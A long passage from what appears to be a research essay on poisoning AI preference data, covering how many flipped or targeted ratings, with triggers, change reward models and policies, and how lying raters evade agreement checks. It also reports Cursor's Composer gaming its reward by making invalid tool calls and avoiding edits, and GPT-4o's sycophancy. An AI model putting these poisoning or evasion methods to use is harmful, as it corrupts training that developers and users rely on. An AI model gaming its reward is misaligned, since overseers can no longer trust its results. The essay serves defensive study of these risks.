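The two results from Baumgärtner and colleagues somewhat support the idea that the number of bad ratings matters. In the larger dataset, the reward model ended up preferring the attacker's answers about as often, even though the poisoned share was less than a quarter as high. But it had already preferred them in 65% of pairs before the attack, so a much smaller increase was enough to reach that rate.

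Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) report in *PoisonBench* that the effect of an attack rises log-linearly with the poisoned share. This does not settle the question either, since in a dataset of fixed size a larger share also means a larger number. The effect also varied widely between models. For each of 22 models, they poisoned 3% of Anthropic's comparisons by adding a trigger and rewriting the winning answers to mention a brand or political subject. On average, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by less than one percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another.

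An attack that succeeds on a reward model or on the training comparisons may not change what the policy writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes two small models trained with DPO on comparisons, 10% of which were poisoned. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in about 99% of the poisoned comparisons, but they produced such answers much less reliably on new prompts. So the 0.3% that Wu and colleagues report for a reward model cannot be compared directly with the 5% that Wang and colleagues used to change a policy.

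### How choosing the labels changes the dose

Flips have more effect when the attacker chooses them carefully. To make answers longer, Wang and colleagues took comparisons that the shorter answer had won and kept those where a clean reward model scored the two answers similarly, so that flipping the label would do little harm to the model's safety. They then flipped the comparisons with the largest difference in length. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. When they flipped the same number at random from all comparisons that a shorter answer had won, it grew only to 74, and the policy also gave more harmful answers.

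Wu and colleagues had a simpler method that often worked as well as their more complex ones. They flipped the labels on the comparisons whose answers most resembled the answer they wanted to promote or demote. This concentrates the bad labels in the data that most influences that answer's reward.

Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model with DPO on clean data, then flipped the comparisons in which it most strongly preferred the winning answer. DPO gives more weight to labels that contradict what the policy has learned, so these flips have a large effect on training. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 gave the poisoned model's answers an average harmfulness rating of 3.4 out of 5, the same as with eight times as many random flips. With 212 random flips the average was only 2.3. After two passes, the larger set of random flips was still more effective.

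This seems to conflict with *Aligning to Illusions*, where flipping the clearest comparisons did less damage than flipping the closest ones, but that experiment measured general damage to a reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues added a trigger to each flipped comparison, so no honest label directly contradicted the flips. The clearest comparisons probably also contained the most harmful answers, which would make them especially useful for this attack.

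A larger dataset can also help the attacker by offering more labels to choose from. A reward model represents each answer with a few thousand features. When there are many more comparisons than features, different sets of flips can produce the same reward model, and the attacker can look for the smallest set. Kusaka and colleagues used this method to cut the number of flips in the RankPoison attack by 8–13% in a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and by 20–30% in one of about 161,000. They couldn't cut any in a dataset of 3,820.

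Flipping fewer labels sometimes weakened the attack. In the larger dataset, answers from Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5-mini became 27% longer, compared with 55% before the reduction. Kusaka and colleagues started by flipping 5% of the labels in each dataset, so the larger one still had more flips after the reduction. The results therefore don't show that larger datasets need fewer flips.

These methods require information that a rater normally doesn't have. Kusaka and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset. Pathmanathan and colleagues' attacker also needs a copy of the model trained on clean data, and a different model is a poor substitute. In their tests, the most influential 0.5% of comparisons for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared 22% of theirs with each other.

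### The share that counts is local

A bad rating has to outweigh the honest ratings that bear on the same behaviour, which may be a tiny part of the dataset. Suppose that on one kind of question, honest raters prefer answer A with probability p, and someone reverses a fraction f of the labels. As with random errors, A then wins in the training data at a rate of

(1 − f) × p + f × (1 − p)

The Bradley-Terry formula turns this rate into a reward gap of ln(rate / (1 − rate)). If p is 0.8 and f is 0.2, A's rate falls from 0.8 to 0.68. A still gets the higher reward, but the gap shrinks by almost half, from 1.39 to 0.75.

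Here f is the local share of bad ratings. If 100 of a dataset's 20,000 ratings are bad, the overall share is 0.5%. Spread evenly, the bad ratings would lower the gap only from 1.39 to 1.37. But if all 100 concern a topic with 50 honest ratings, the local share is 67%. With p still at 0.8, A's rate on that topic falls to 0.4 and the gap to −0.41, so the reward model prefers B.

A targeted rater can do better than reversing honest labels by voting for B every time. If there are h honest ratings on the topic, the number of votes needed to bring A and B level is

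(2p − 1) × h

With 50 honest ratings and p at 0.8, the attacker needs 30 votes. The formula does not include the size of the whole dataset, so the attacker would still need 30 votes if the developer collected a million more honest ratings on other topics.

Honest data does protect the model if it covers the topic. Suppose the developer collects 100 times as many honest ratings, and the same share of them are on the topic. The topic then has 5,000 honest ratings, and the attacker's 100 make up 2% of its total. If the attacker's ratings are reversed labels, the reward gap is 1.31, close to its original value. An attacker who always votes for B would need 3,000 votes to make B's reward equal to A's. In this case the number of bad ratings needed grows with the dataset, as expected if their share is what matters.

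*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a more general form of this argument for its simplified version of DPO. To reach a target policy exactly, an attacker must flip at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

labels. Here g is the gradient of the training loss on the honest data, calculated at the target policy. Its length, ‖g‖, measures how hard the honest data would push the policy away from the target. Comparisons on which the honest policy and the target policy agree add nothing to that push, however many there are. Comparisons on which they differ do add to it, so the minimum number of flips rises roughly in proportion to the honest data that opposes the target.

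This explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies. Souly and colleagues added unrelated data, which kept the local share constant, so they found that the number mattered. Wang and colleagues tried to make the model give longer answers on every subject. Almost every comparison between answers of different lengths is relevant to that goal, so their attack had to outweigh a large part of the dataset.

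Pathmanathan and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, as they used the same dataset for both of their attacks. With a trigger, flipping a selected 0.5% of ratings worked, and no honest ratings directly opposed the flips. Without a trigger, the flips had to outweigh honest ratings about harmful answers in general, and even flipping a selected 25% only had the same effect as flipping a random 50%.

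But local share can't explain every result. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, only the poisoned documents contained the trigger, yet 100 of them failed where 250 succeeded. A model needs a certain number of examples to learn a behaviour, even when nothing contradicts them.

The overall share can also matter when there is a separate reward model. Rando and Tramèr's attack failed with smaller amounts of poisoned data even though no honest label contradicted it there either, partly because the trigger rarely appeared during reinforcement learning. More honest data could therefore dilute that attack even if none of it contained the trigger.

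The boundaries of a topic are also uncertain, so nobody can simply count the ratings that belong to it. A model applies what it learns from one prompt to similar ones, so honest ratings about one company might protect it from lies about another, or have no effect. But Clarke and colleagues found that honest data close to the attacker's subject can help a model recognise the trigger.

### How many ratings one person supplies

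How much damage one person could do depends heavily on how the developer recruits raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. The median rater supplied 67 comparisons, or 0.03% of the total. In PRISM, the dataset with raters from 75 countries, the median rater supplied 19 out of 27,172, or 0.07%.

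Anthropic's 2022 data was far more concentrated. Roughly 20 of Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers produced about 80% of it. The published dataset has about 169,000 comparisons from 115 people, according to Zhang, Milli and colleagues. If the same concentration held throughout, the busiest 20 would have averaged about 6,800 comparisons each, 100 times as many as the median rater in Community Alignment. Small teams were common at the time. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and compare the model's answers, so the average contractor did about 2.5% of the work.

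One of Anthropic's busiest workers could therefore have supplied several of the doses in the table. The 0.3% from Wu and colleagues would be about 500 comparisons in Anthropic's dataset, less than a tenth of such a worker's output. In Community Alignment it would be 700 comparisons, the work of about ten typical raters. RankPoison's 16,500 flips would be too many for any one person in either project.

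Even a rater with enough ratings can flip only the comparisons in their own queue. Pathmanathan and colleagues chose their 212 comparisons from a dataset of 42,537. A rater who handled 4% of that dataset would see about 1,700 comparisons. If the developer assigned them at random, they would include only about eight of those 212. The rater could still flip 212 labels, but that would be an eighth of everything they rated, and most of those flips would have less effect. A dose of 0.5% is therefore realistic for someone who can tamper with the whole dataset, but a single rater would probably need a higher one.

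Raters who write their own prompts, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did, can create influential comparisons rather than wait for them to appear. Only one person rated each prompt in that project. Raters in Community Alignment worked partly from prompts the researchers supplied, but wrote every later message in a conversation themselves.

Under these conditions, even a typical rater could dominate an obscure topic. If honest raters prefer A 80% of the time, 67 votes for B would outweigh up to 111 honest ratings. It is less clear that 67 ratings are enough for a model to learn the new behaviour. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages, but they wrote the answers themselves. Hillel and colleagues' smallest reported success with ratings alone used 100 ratings in a multiple-choice test.

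## Does frequent updating on few ratings give one person more power?

Updating on few ratings could give a rogue rater more influence, because each rating carries more weight. But a live loop could also correct that influence, since honest users can mark down whatever the rogue rater promoted.

Researchers have hardly tested this. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites seven experiments on poisoning offline RLHF but only one paper on attacking online RLHF. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), a study of helpful users and trolls talking to a deployed chatbot, did not examine repeated updates. No published experiment appears to have placed one dishonest rater among honest ones while a chatbot kept learning from all of them. The available evidence comes from an unusually efficient training method, from theory,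 and from feedback loops that failed for other reasons.

### Learning from a tenth of the ratings

An online loop can need surprisingly few ratings. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters at Google DeepMind. Instead of human raters, they used a larger model trained on real people's ratings. It scored two answers, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into a probability of choosing each one, and picked at random according to those probabilities, so it sometimes chose the lower-scoring answer.

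Their most efficient method works through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. The policy writes 16 candidate answers to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. A reward model with 100 small networks attached makes 100 predictions about which answer in each pair a rater would choose.
3. The algorithm selects the pair on which these predictions vary most, and the simulated rater chooses between its two answers.
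4. The 64 choices update the reward model.
5. The policy trains on the new rewards, both for these prompts and for another 64 that no rater has seen.

The small networks start from different random weights. Their outputs converge where earlier choices have settled a question and still differ elsewhere, so another choice would be most informative where the outputs differ most.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched offline training on 200,000. The team extrapolates that a million choices would match offline training on a billion. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The team prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every reward signal.

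All the choices came from the same simulator, and the team did not test a rogue rater, so the effect of one is inferred from how the method works.

### One rater's share of a smaller budget

A thousand bad ratings are 0.5% of 200,000 but 5% of 20,000. Rando and Tramèr's attack changed the policy at about 5%, but they used a trigger and a fixed dataset, so their threshold may not apply to a live feedback loop.

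How much influence one person gains depends on whether the developer collects fewer ratings from each person or uses fewer people. Suppose 200 people each supply 1,000 ratings, so each person's share is 0.5% of the total. If the developer keeps all 200 but collects only 100 ratings from each, everyone's share is still 0.5%. If it keeps only 20 people and each still supplies 1,000 ratings, each person's share rises to 5%. A small team is easier to train and manage, so a developer may well prefer it.

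A rater's share of a single batch can be larger still. When 20 people work at once, each supplies about three of the 64 labels. If only four people work at night, each supplies 16, or a quarter of the update. Asghari and colleagues cap the size of each update, which limits how far one bad batch can move the model but doesn't reduce a rater's share of that movement.

With few ratings, the result also depends more on who judges which answer, even if everyone is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) simulated a project in which 104 people each judged the safety of three chatbot answers, with three people per answer. Past judgements were then used to assign each answer to the people most likely to call it unsafe, without changing anyone's workload or any judgement. A model trained on the results flagged 72% of new answers as unsafe, compared with 16% under ordinary assignments.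 With a different split of the same data, the rate rose only from 0% to 5%.

In the experiment, the person who assigned the work had this power, which a rater normally does not have. But raters who choose their own prompts decide which subjects they judge, and when each answer gets only a few judgements, few others balance theirs.

### How hard one label pulls

The reward model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry update, in which a choice has more effect the less likely the model rated it. If the model gives answer A a 90% chance of winning, a label for A has a weight of 0.1 and a label for B has a weight of 0.9, so one contrary label counts as much as nine that agree with the model. This is also true of offline training, but a small batch has fewer other labels to offset the contrary one.

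In an extreme case, all 64 comparisons in a batch concern the same choice between A and B. Honest raters supply 48 of the labels and pick A 90% of the time, which the model already predicts correctly. Their labels then cancel out on average, because about 43 weak pulls towards A balance about five strong ones towards B. If one rogue rater supplies the other 16 labels and always picks B, those labels add a pull of 16 × 0.9, or 14.4, towards B, so a quarter of the labels determine the direction of the whole update.

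However, the pull weakens as the model moves. If honest raters choose A with frequency q and the model predicts A with probability p, the average honest label pulls towards A with a force of

q × (1 − p) − (1 − q) × p = q − p

The further the prediction falls below the honest frequency, the harder honest raters pull it back. If the rogue rater picks B in a quarter of the labels in every batch, the prediction settles at 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5%. A is still ahead, but the reward gap shrinks from 2.20 to 0.73. If the rogue rater then leaves and honest raters supply all 64 labels, their first batch pulls towards A with a total force of 64 × 0.225, or 14.4, which equals the rogue rater's original push.

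The 67.5% does not depend on batch size. A rater who supplies a quarter of the labels would push the prediction to the same level in batches of 6,400. Small batches mainly make the model swing more before it reaches that level, which matters if the developer releases it to users during a swing. The rater needs a large share of the ratings over many batches to have lasting influence.

Weng, He and Zhou reach a similar conclusion for a more general case in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025). They study online training with a modified loss function, in which each label is corrupt with probability α. Leaving out constants and privacy terms, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most

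κ × (√(log(N × T) / T) + α)

where T is the number of comparisons, N is the number of policies the method can choose from, and κ measures how hard it is to explore them. More comparisons shrink the part under the square root but not α. Their limit for offline training has the same form, with a different κ that depends on how well the fixed dataset covers good answers. In this theory, moving from offline to online training does not make the damage grow any faster with the share of bad labels.

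The result assumes that the adversary chooses the false labels without looking at any other data. A rogue rater in a live loop can watch how the model's answers change and adjust their ratings in response.

### How a changed model changes the next ratings

A successful push makes the promoted behaviour appear more often. If the policy gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 candidates contains it is 15%. If early ratings raise the rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%. Both rogue and honest raters then see it more often, so the effect depends on who rates that subject.

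In each round of Asghari and colleagues' method, raters compare only about a quarter of the pairs used to train the policy. The reward model labels the rest, including every pair for the 64 unseen prompts, so a false pattern it has learned can affect other questions within the same update.

Selecting the most uncertain pairs could also help a rogue rater. If half the small networks predict a 90% chance that A is preferred to B and the other half predict 10%, the algorithm is likely to select that pair for rating. A few false labels could make the networks agree on B. The algorithm would then usually select pairs that differ in some other way, so honest raters would get fewer chances to correct the error. Honest early labels would be just as influential, which is why the method needs so few of them.

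The closest experiment to this situation is in *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), though it had no malicious rater. A very small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 made 30 attempts a day to buy things in a simulated online shop. A separate model read the simulated customer's reaction to each attempt and judged whether it had gone well. Each night, the shopping model trained on the attempts judged successful. When the true outcome was used to pick those attempts instead, the shopping model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week.

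The judging model sometimes counted politeness as approval. One customer wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left without any shoes, and the failed attempt entered training as a success. A run had at most six attempts to learn from on its first night, so one failure could be most of that night's data. Of 20 runs with this kind of judge, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from any attempt.

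These runs did not recover, because the model had stopped buying anything and so produced almost no successes for later feedback to reward. One run was still at zero after 60 days. In another version of the experiment, the model was trained only once it had five new attempts, and each attempt counted once, however many steps it took. Two of five runs still failed, compared with three of five before, which is too small a difference to show that waiting helped.

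A rogue rater in a chatbot's feedback loop would probably find it harder to cause such a collapse. Kongsilp trained the model to copy whole attempts, which is a stronger form of feedback than a choice between two answers, and the model had only 600 million parameters. It learned little besides how to finish a purchase, so losing one habit ruined its score. But the experiment shows that later ratings can correct a mistake only if the model still sometimes behaves well enough to earn good ones.

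### When later ratings undo an error

In another experiment, a model recovered quickly. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on users' replies to each answer. The method compares how likely the model was to write its answer before and after seeing the user's reply, then makes the words that the reply supports more likely.

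The experiment used one simulated user who liked short, casual answers. The judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in over 85% of cases after 50 interactions, and in over 95% after 200. In a separate run, the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, and the model quickly switched to the opposite style.

This supports both sides of the dispute. A user with no competition can change a model within an hour or two of conversation, and an equally determined user can change it back. The same model played the user and judged the results, so the figures may overstate how well the method works. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report similar speed for a system that learns from users' replies during use. It adapted to simulated users' preferences in about ten sessions.

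This speed is the goal when each person has their own copy of the model. In a shared model, other people have to counter the rogue rater's feedback with their own. Many people will object if the model becomes rude to everyone, but perhaps nobody will if it gives bad advice about an obscure product, where the rogue rater supplies a large share of the ratings. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot by itself distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model.

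### Fast loops with large batches

A fast loop doesn't have to rely on few ratings. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes how Cursor releases a version of Tab, its edit-suggestion model, and collects the data for the next training step within 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which is at least 25 million per step. A programmer who triggers 5,000 of them supplies at most 0.02%. Ten ratings in one of Anthropic's weekly updates in 2022 were about 0.2% of the new data, so a loop that runs many times a day can give one person less influence than a weekly one.

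That protection is weaker for rare kinds of code. Cursor illustrates its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. Under this reward, the model should show a suggestion only if it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. If honest users accept a kind of suggestion 20% of the time, the model should learn to hide it. But if a rogue user supplies just over 6% of the reactions to it and always accepts, the acceptance rate passes 25% and the model should keep showing it. One acceptance counts as much as three rejections, which helps someone who wants to promote bad code. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, so the actual threshold may differ.

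The five-hour loop for Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, has an extra safeguard. Jackson and colleagues release a new version only if several sets of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, show no significant decline. These tests should catch general damage but could miss a change to one narrow behaviour, as the general-knowledge test did in Hillel and colleagues' experiment.

Composer has also learned unwanted behavior from flaws in the reward. At first, the training system discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Later, it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose points for code it did not write. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward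 before edits became too rare.

No user caused either problem, and neither depended on a small batch. Large batches dilute one person's ratings but don't correct an error in how the system turns everyone's reactions into rewards.

### Two failures without a rogue rater

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that pre-release tests can have the same weakness as the training data. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it believes the new reward signal based on users' votes, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

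OpenAI tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so a preference for flattery could improve both the reward in training and the result of the trial. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

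OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early use and internal signals showed that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The correction came from people who watched the model and intervened, not from more training on the same kind of votes, which might have made the flattery worse.

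A rogue rater's vote has more effect when the developer gives more weight to the signal based on votes, or weakens another signal that opposes it. Counting one person's ratings is therefore not enough to measure their influence. The GPT-4o feedback loop was not fast, however, as OpenAI had released only five major updates to the model in about a year.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a much older accident that reversed every rating. The researchers were training an OpenAI model to continue stories in a positive tone when a code change flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what raters liked least. The change also flipped the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the text stayed fluent.

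The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model quickly learned to write only such text, even when the story began innocently. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

No single rater could reverse everyone's ratings, so the accident is far worse than a rogue rater's attack. But it shows that honest raters protect a model only if the system handles their ratings correctly. Once the sign was wrong, marking the explicit text down more firmly would only have taught the model to produce more of it. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving every rater a way to stop training, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to halt an assembly line. A rogue rater could stop training needlessly, but that would do less harm than a night of bad training.

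### Time to check the ratings

In the same project, Ziegler and colleagues collected ratings during training and retrained the reward model 19 times in a run. By the time the company supplying the raters identified someone as unreliable, some of that person's ratings might already have entered training. The team often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had ended.

It also missed a shortcut that its raters may have taken. The model learned to summarise news articles by copying whole sentences, and raters preferred the results to summaries written by people. Copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy, so raters who mainly checked for copying could work quickly. Ziegler and colleagues partly blamed online data collection, which had made quality control harder.

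They planned to collect future ratings in batches, train the reward model on each batch, and keep it fixed while the policy trained. This gives the developer time to inspect the ratings before they affect anyone. The developer can also delete a bad rater's work and retrain the reward model from scratch on the remaining data. Asghari and colleagues' online method adjusts the existing models after each batch, so removing a rater's influence later would probably mean returning to an earlier version and repeating everything since.

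Asghari and colleagues also tested a slower method that retrained both models from their starting points after every 25,600 choices. It did better than offline training but needed more ratings than their most efficient loop, and retraining more often would have required too much computation. A developer who wants time to check raters may therefore need more ratings, more computation or both.

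## Can checks catch a rater who lies only about some things?

A developer who slows down a feedback loop to inspect the ratings still needs a test that identifies the dishonest rater. The usual test compares each rater's overall agreement rate with everyone else's. That rate is an average over all subjects, so a rater's honest work hides lies about a few of them. If a contractor rates 1,000 comparisons and lies in only 50, all about one company, 95% of the record is still honest.

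Statistical models of raters often assume that each person behaves the same way throughout. Both Dawid-Skene and Liu and colleagues' model of careless raters do this, so under either one, a contractor who lies only about some things would look slightly careless about everything. The developer also can't easily trace damage in a trained model back to the contractor because, as Liu and colleagues point out, companies pool each person's ratings with other people's, and often with AI-generated data, before training.

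### How many shared items it takes

Suppose two honest raters agree on a fraction a of items, and a rogue rater reverses a fraction t of their own judgements. On a reversed item, the rogue agrees with an honest rater only where two honest raters would have disagreed, which happens at a rate of 1 − a. The rogue's agreement rate is therefore

(1 − t) × a + t × (1 − a) = a − t × (2a − 1)

If a is 0.73, reversing every judgement lowers the rate from 73% to 27%. Reversing one in five lowers it to 63.8%, and reversing one in twenty lowers it only to 70.7%.

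Chance also moves the rate. Over 100 shared items, an honest rater's result typically strays from 73% by about 4.4 points. Suppose the developer accepts a 5% risk of flagging an honest rater and wants an 80% chance of catching the rogue. The drop then has to be about 2.5 times as large as the typical chance movement, which gives

shared items needed ≈ 6.18 × a × (1 − a) / (t × (2a − 1))²

With a at 0.73, the formula gives about 6 items for a rater who reverses everything, 144 for one who reverses a fifth, and 2,300 for one who reverses a twentieth. Halving the share of lies quadruples the number of items. The formula is only a rough approximation when the number of items is very small, but an exact calculation also gives six for the rater who reverses everything. Flagging anyone who agrees on two or fewer of six items would flag 4.9% of honest raters and 80% of those who reverse everything.

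Checks therefore catch the reversing rater almost at once. They also catch the random rater fairly quickly, after about 23 shared items, because someone who always guesses agrees only half the time. A targeted rater may be even harder to find than the formula suggests, because someone who always favours one company will agree with honest raters whenever that company's answer is better.

A rate of 73% is realistic for comparisons of model answers. The contractors who supplied training data for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed 72.6% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people who compared summaries agreed 73% of the time. Newer figures vary with the task. In *TaP* (2025), people who compared two models' answers and could call a tie agreed close to 80% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which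 of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time, although all the people counted had passed two attention checks.

The table shows how much this matters. It also includes the 63% that Bai and colleagues found between their researchers and crowdworkers.

| Agreement between honest raters | Rogue reverses everything | Reverses one in five | Reverses one in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
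| 80% | 3 items | 69 | 1,100 |
| 73% | 6 | 144 | 2,300 |
| 63% | 21 | 530 | 8,500 |
| 56% | 106 | 2,600 | 42,000 |

Comparing each rater with a panel helps a little. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority verdict of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. At 77%, the developer needs 94 shared items instead of 144 to catch a rater who reverses one in five verdicts, but three other people have to judge each item. Discussion helps far more. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. At 95%, fewer than 200 shared items would expose a rater who reverses one in twenty. But a company can't discuss every pair of answers, and people who confer don't give independent verdicts.

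Even unlimited shared items would not always separate dishonest raters from honest ones, because honest raters differ in how often they agree with others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, the correlation between one person's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.777 to 0.923. If honest raters' true agreement rates averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of three points, a cut-off that flagged 5% of honest raters would catch more than nine in ten raters who reverse a fifth of their judgements. It would catch fewer than one in five who reverse a twentieth, however many items they share with others.

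### Many raters and many subjects

A developer usually has to test every rater rather than one suspect. Among 1,000 honest raters, a 5% false-alarm rate flags 50 people. To keep the risk of even one false alarm across the group near 5%, the developer has to make each test strict enough to wrongly flag only one honest rater in 20,000. The number of shared items needed then rises from 6 to about 21, from 144 to about 520, and from 2,300 to about 8,300.

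Few people supply that many ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. Over 6,400 people took part, and each item needed ratings from three to five of them. The final dataset has 40,476 items, or roughly 19 to 32 ratings per person, leaving out discarded items. Every rating could be compared with others, but the average rater supplied barely enough for a check to catch them even if they reversed every one. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. If other people had judged all of those, a test of one suspect could find a rater who reversed about 30% of them.

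Some datasets don't allow the test. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, could not compare groups of raters in PRISM because each conversation had only one participant, so no two people rated the same item. Most feedback from a public chatbot has the same structure.

A patient rater can also hide a fixed number of lies by doing more honest work. The smallest successful attack Hillel and colleagues reported used 100 poisoned ratings. If a contractor tells 100 lies in 1,000 comparisons, t is 0.1 and the developer needs about 576 shared items, more than half of the contractor's work. If the contractor spreads the same 100 lies over 2,000 comparisons, the developer needs 2,300 shared items, which is more than the contractor has rated. The number needed exceeds the number available after about 1,700 comparisons, or less than two weeks' work at 1,000 a week. Beyond that point, a test of overall agreement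 misses the liar more than one time in five, even if someone else judges every item.

Testing each subject separately avoids this dilution. A contractor who always lies about one company has a t of 1 there, so six shared items about the company would be enough. But a developer who doesn't know which subject to test has to test them all. Checking 1,000 raters on 100 subjects takes 100,000 tests, and guarding against false alarms across all of them raises the number of shared items needed from six to about 30. If the contractor rated 50 answers about the company and the developer has a tenth of all items judged twice, only about five will be shared.

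Checks by subject can work on popular subjects, where honest ratings already limit the damage. They are weakest on obscure subjects, where one person can supply a large share of the ratings. The developer could improve the odds of catching a dishonest rater by sending more items to a second rater whenever one person supplies most of the ratings on a subject.

### Passing the test without doing the job

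A simpler weakness of gold questions is the pass mark. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings of Figure Eight, a crowdsourcing platform. Workers had to judge at least four gold questions and get 70% right. A rater who answered everything else correctly could lie about one subject and still pass, as long as that subject made up no more than 30% of the gold questions.

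Groups of workers can also learn to recognise gold questions. Good gold questions are expensive to write, so all workers get them from the same small set, and each one appears more often than an ordinary question. Checco and colleagues used logs from two real projects, with 336 and 230 workers, to simulate workers who pooled information about the questions they had seen. The simulated workers answered carefully only when the shared system marked a question as a likely test. Their average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above 70%, and in some versions of the simulation they eventually finished pages in a fifth of the original time.

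A lone rogue would gain little from this method. When only 10% of workers colluded, the time saved was negligible, and gold questions were harder to recognise when there were more of them. Real workers who tried the system spent more time on the marked questions without neglecting the others, so their work improved.

Adding gold questions also helps less once raters do just enough to pass. According to Liu and colleagues, the randomness in a pass-or-fail verdict then shrinks only in proportion to 1 / √(n × log n), where n is the number of questions, instead of exponentially.

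A trial period tests only how people behave during the trial. Raters for HelpSteer, an earlier Nvidia dataset, had to pass a training course and preliminary assignments before they could join. This can exclude people who can't do the work, but a capable person who plans to lie later will pass. There is also little evidence that screening improves agreement. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, contractors who had passed a screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same suppliers, hired without a test, agreed 77.3% of the time. However, the comparison wasn't designed to evaluate screening.

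Earlier honest work also helps hide a rater who starts lying later. If a rater makes 500 honest comparisons and then reverses the next 100, lies make up a sixth of the total but all of the latest 100. Testing recent work separately would reveal the change quickly, but the extra tests would raise more false alarms.

Raters who copy one another raise their own agreement rates and can outvote an honest rater. Random assignment limits this. A group with 5% of accounts holds a majority in only 0.7% of panels of three, but one with 20% holds a majority in about 10%. The risk is higher if raters can choose their items, because the group can then choose the same ones.

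### Answers written by language models

A rater who submits a language model's choices may look better than one who does the work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models and crowd workers with human coders on labelling tasks from 14 papers, using 20 texts from each. Agreement with the coders averaged 0.33 for models and 0.20 for crowd workers, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models came closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 papers. *TaP* found a similar pattern in preference ratings, where people agreed with models up to 90% of the time and with each other nearly 80% of the time.

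An agreement check would therefore favour the person who takes this shortcut. Wang and colleagues prohibited language-model tools in HelpSteer3, but we can't tell from a high agreement rate whether everyone obeyed. Nobody knows how many preference raters use such tools. If many rely on the same model, they will repeat its mistakes, and a majority vote will not remove those mistakes. A targeted rater could also use a model to produce the honest ratings, and so hide a few lies among thousands of good ratings with little effort.

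One possible check is to show a rater the same two answers again in the opposite order. Jha had three openly available models judge comparisons from MultiPref in both orders, and they reversed their choice in 24% to 45% of cases. A rater who relied on one of these models might fail a repeat test that an attentive person would pass. But all three were small enough to run on a single workstation, and stronger models may be less sensitive to order.

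### Spam, mistaken bans and traded accounts

Public reports of fraud mostly concern people who cheat for money, not people who want to change a model. The most detailed case involves Scale AI, which supplies raters and other data workers to AI companies. In 2025, Inc. magazine reported on internal documents from a Scale AI programme called Bulba Experts, which helped train Google's AI systems. According to Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the documents describe workers who, between March 2023 and April 2024, submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT.

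Former contractors told Inc. that many of these people got paid, and that some returned after the company caught them. A former manager said Scale AI once assigned 800 spammers to a single team and had too few people to track them down. Scale AI disputed the story, saying it had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers.

Gibberish is the easiest kind of bad work to detect, and recognising it doesn't take 144 shared items. If the former workers are right, the checks found problems but too few people were available to act on them. If the spammers on a team submit similar machine-written answers, a careful rater on that team will disagree with the majority.

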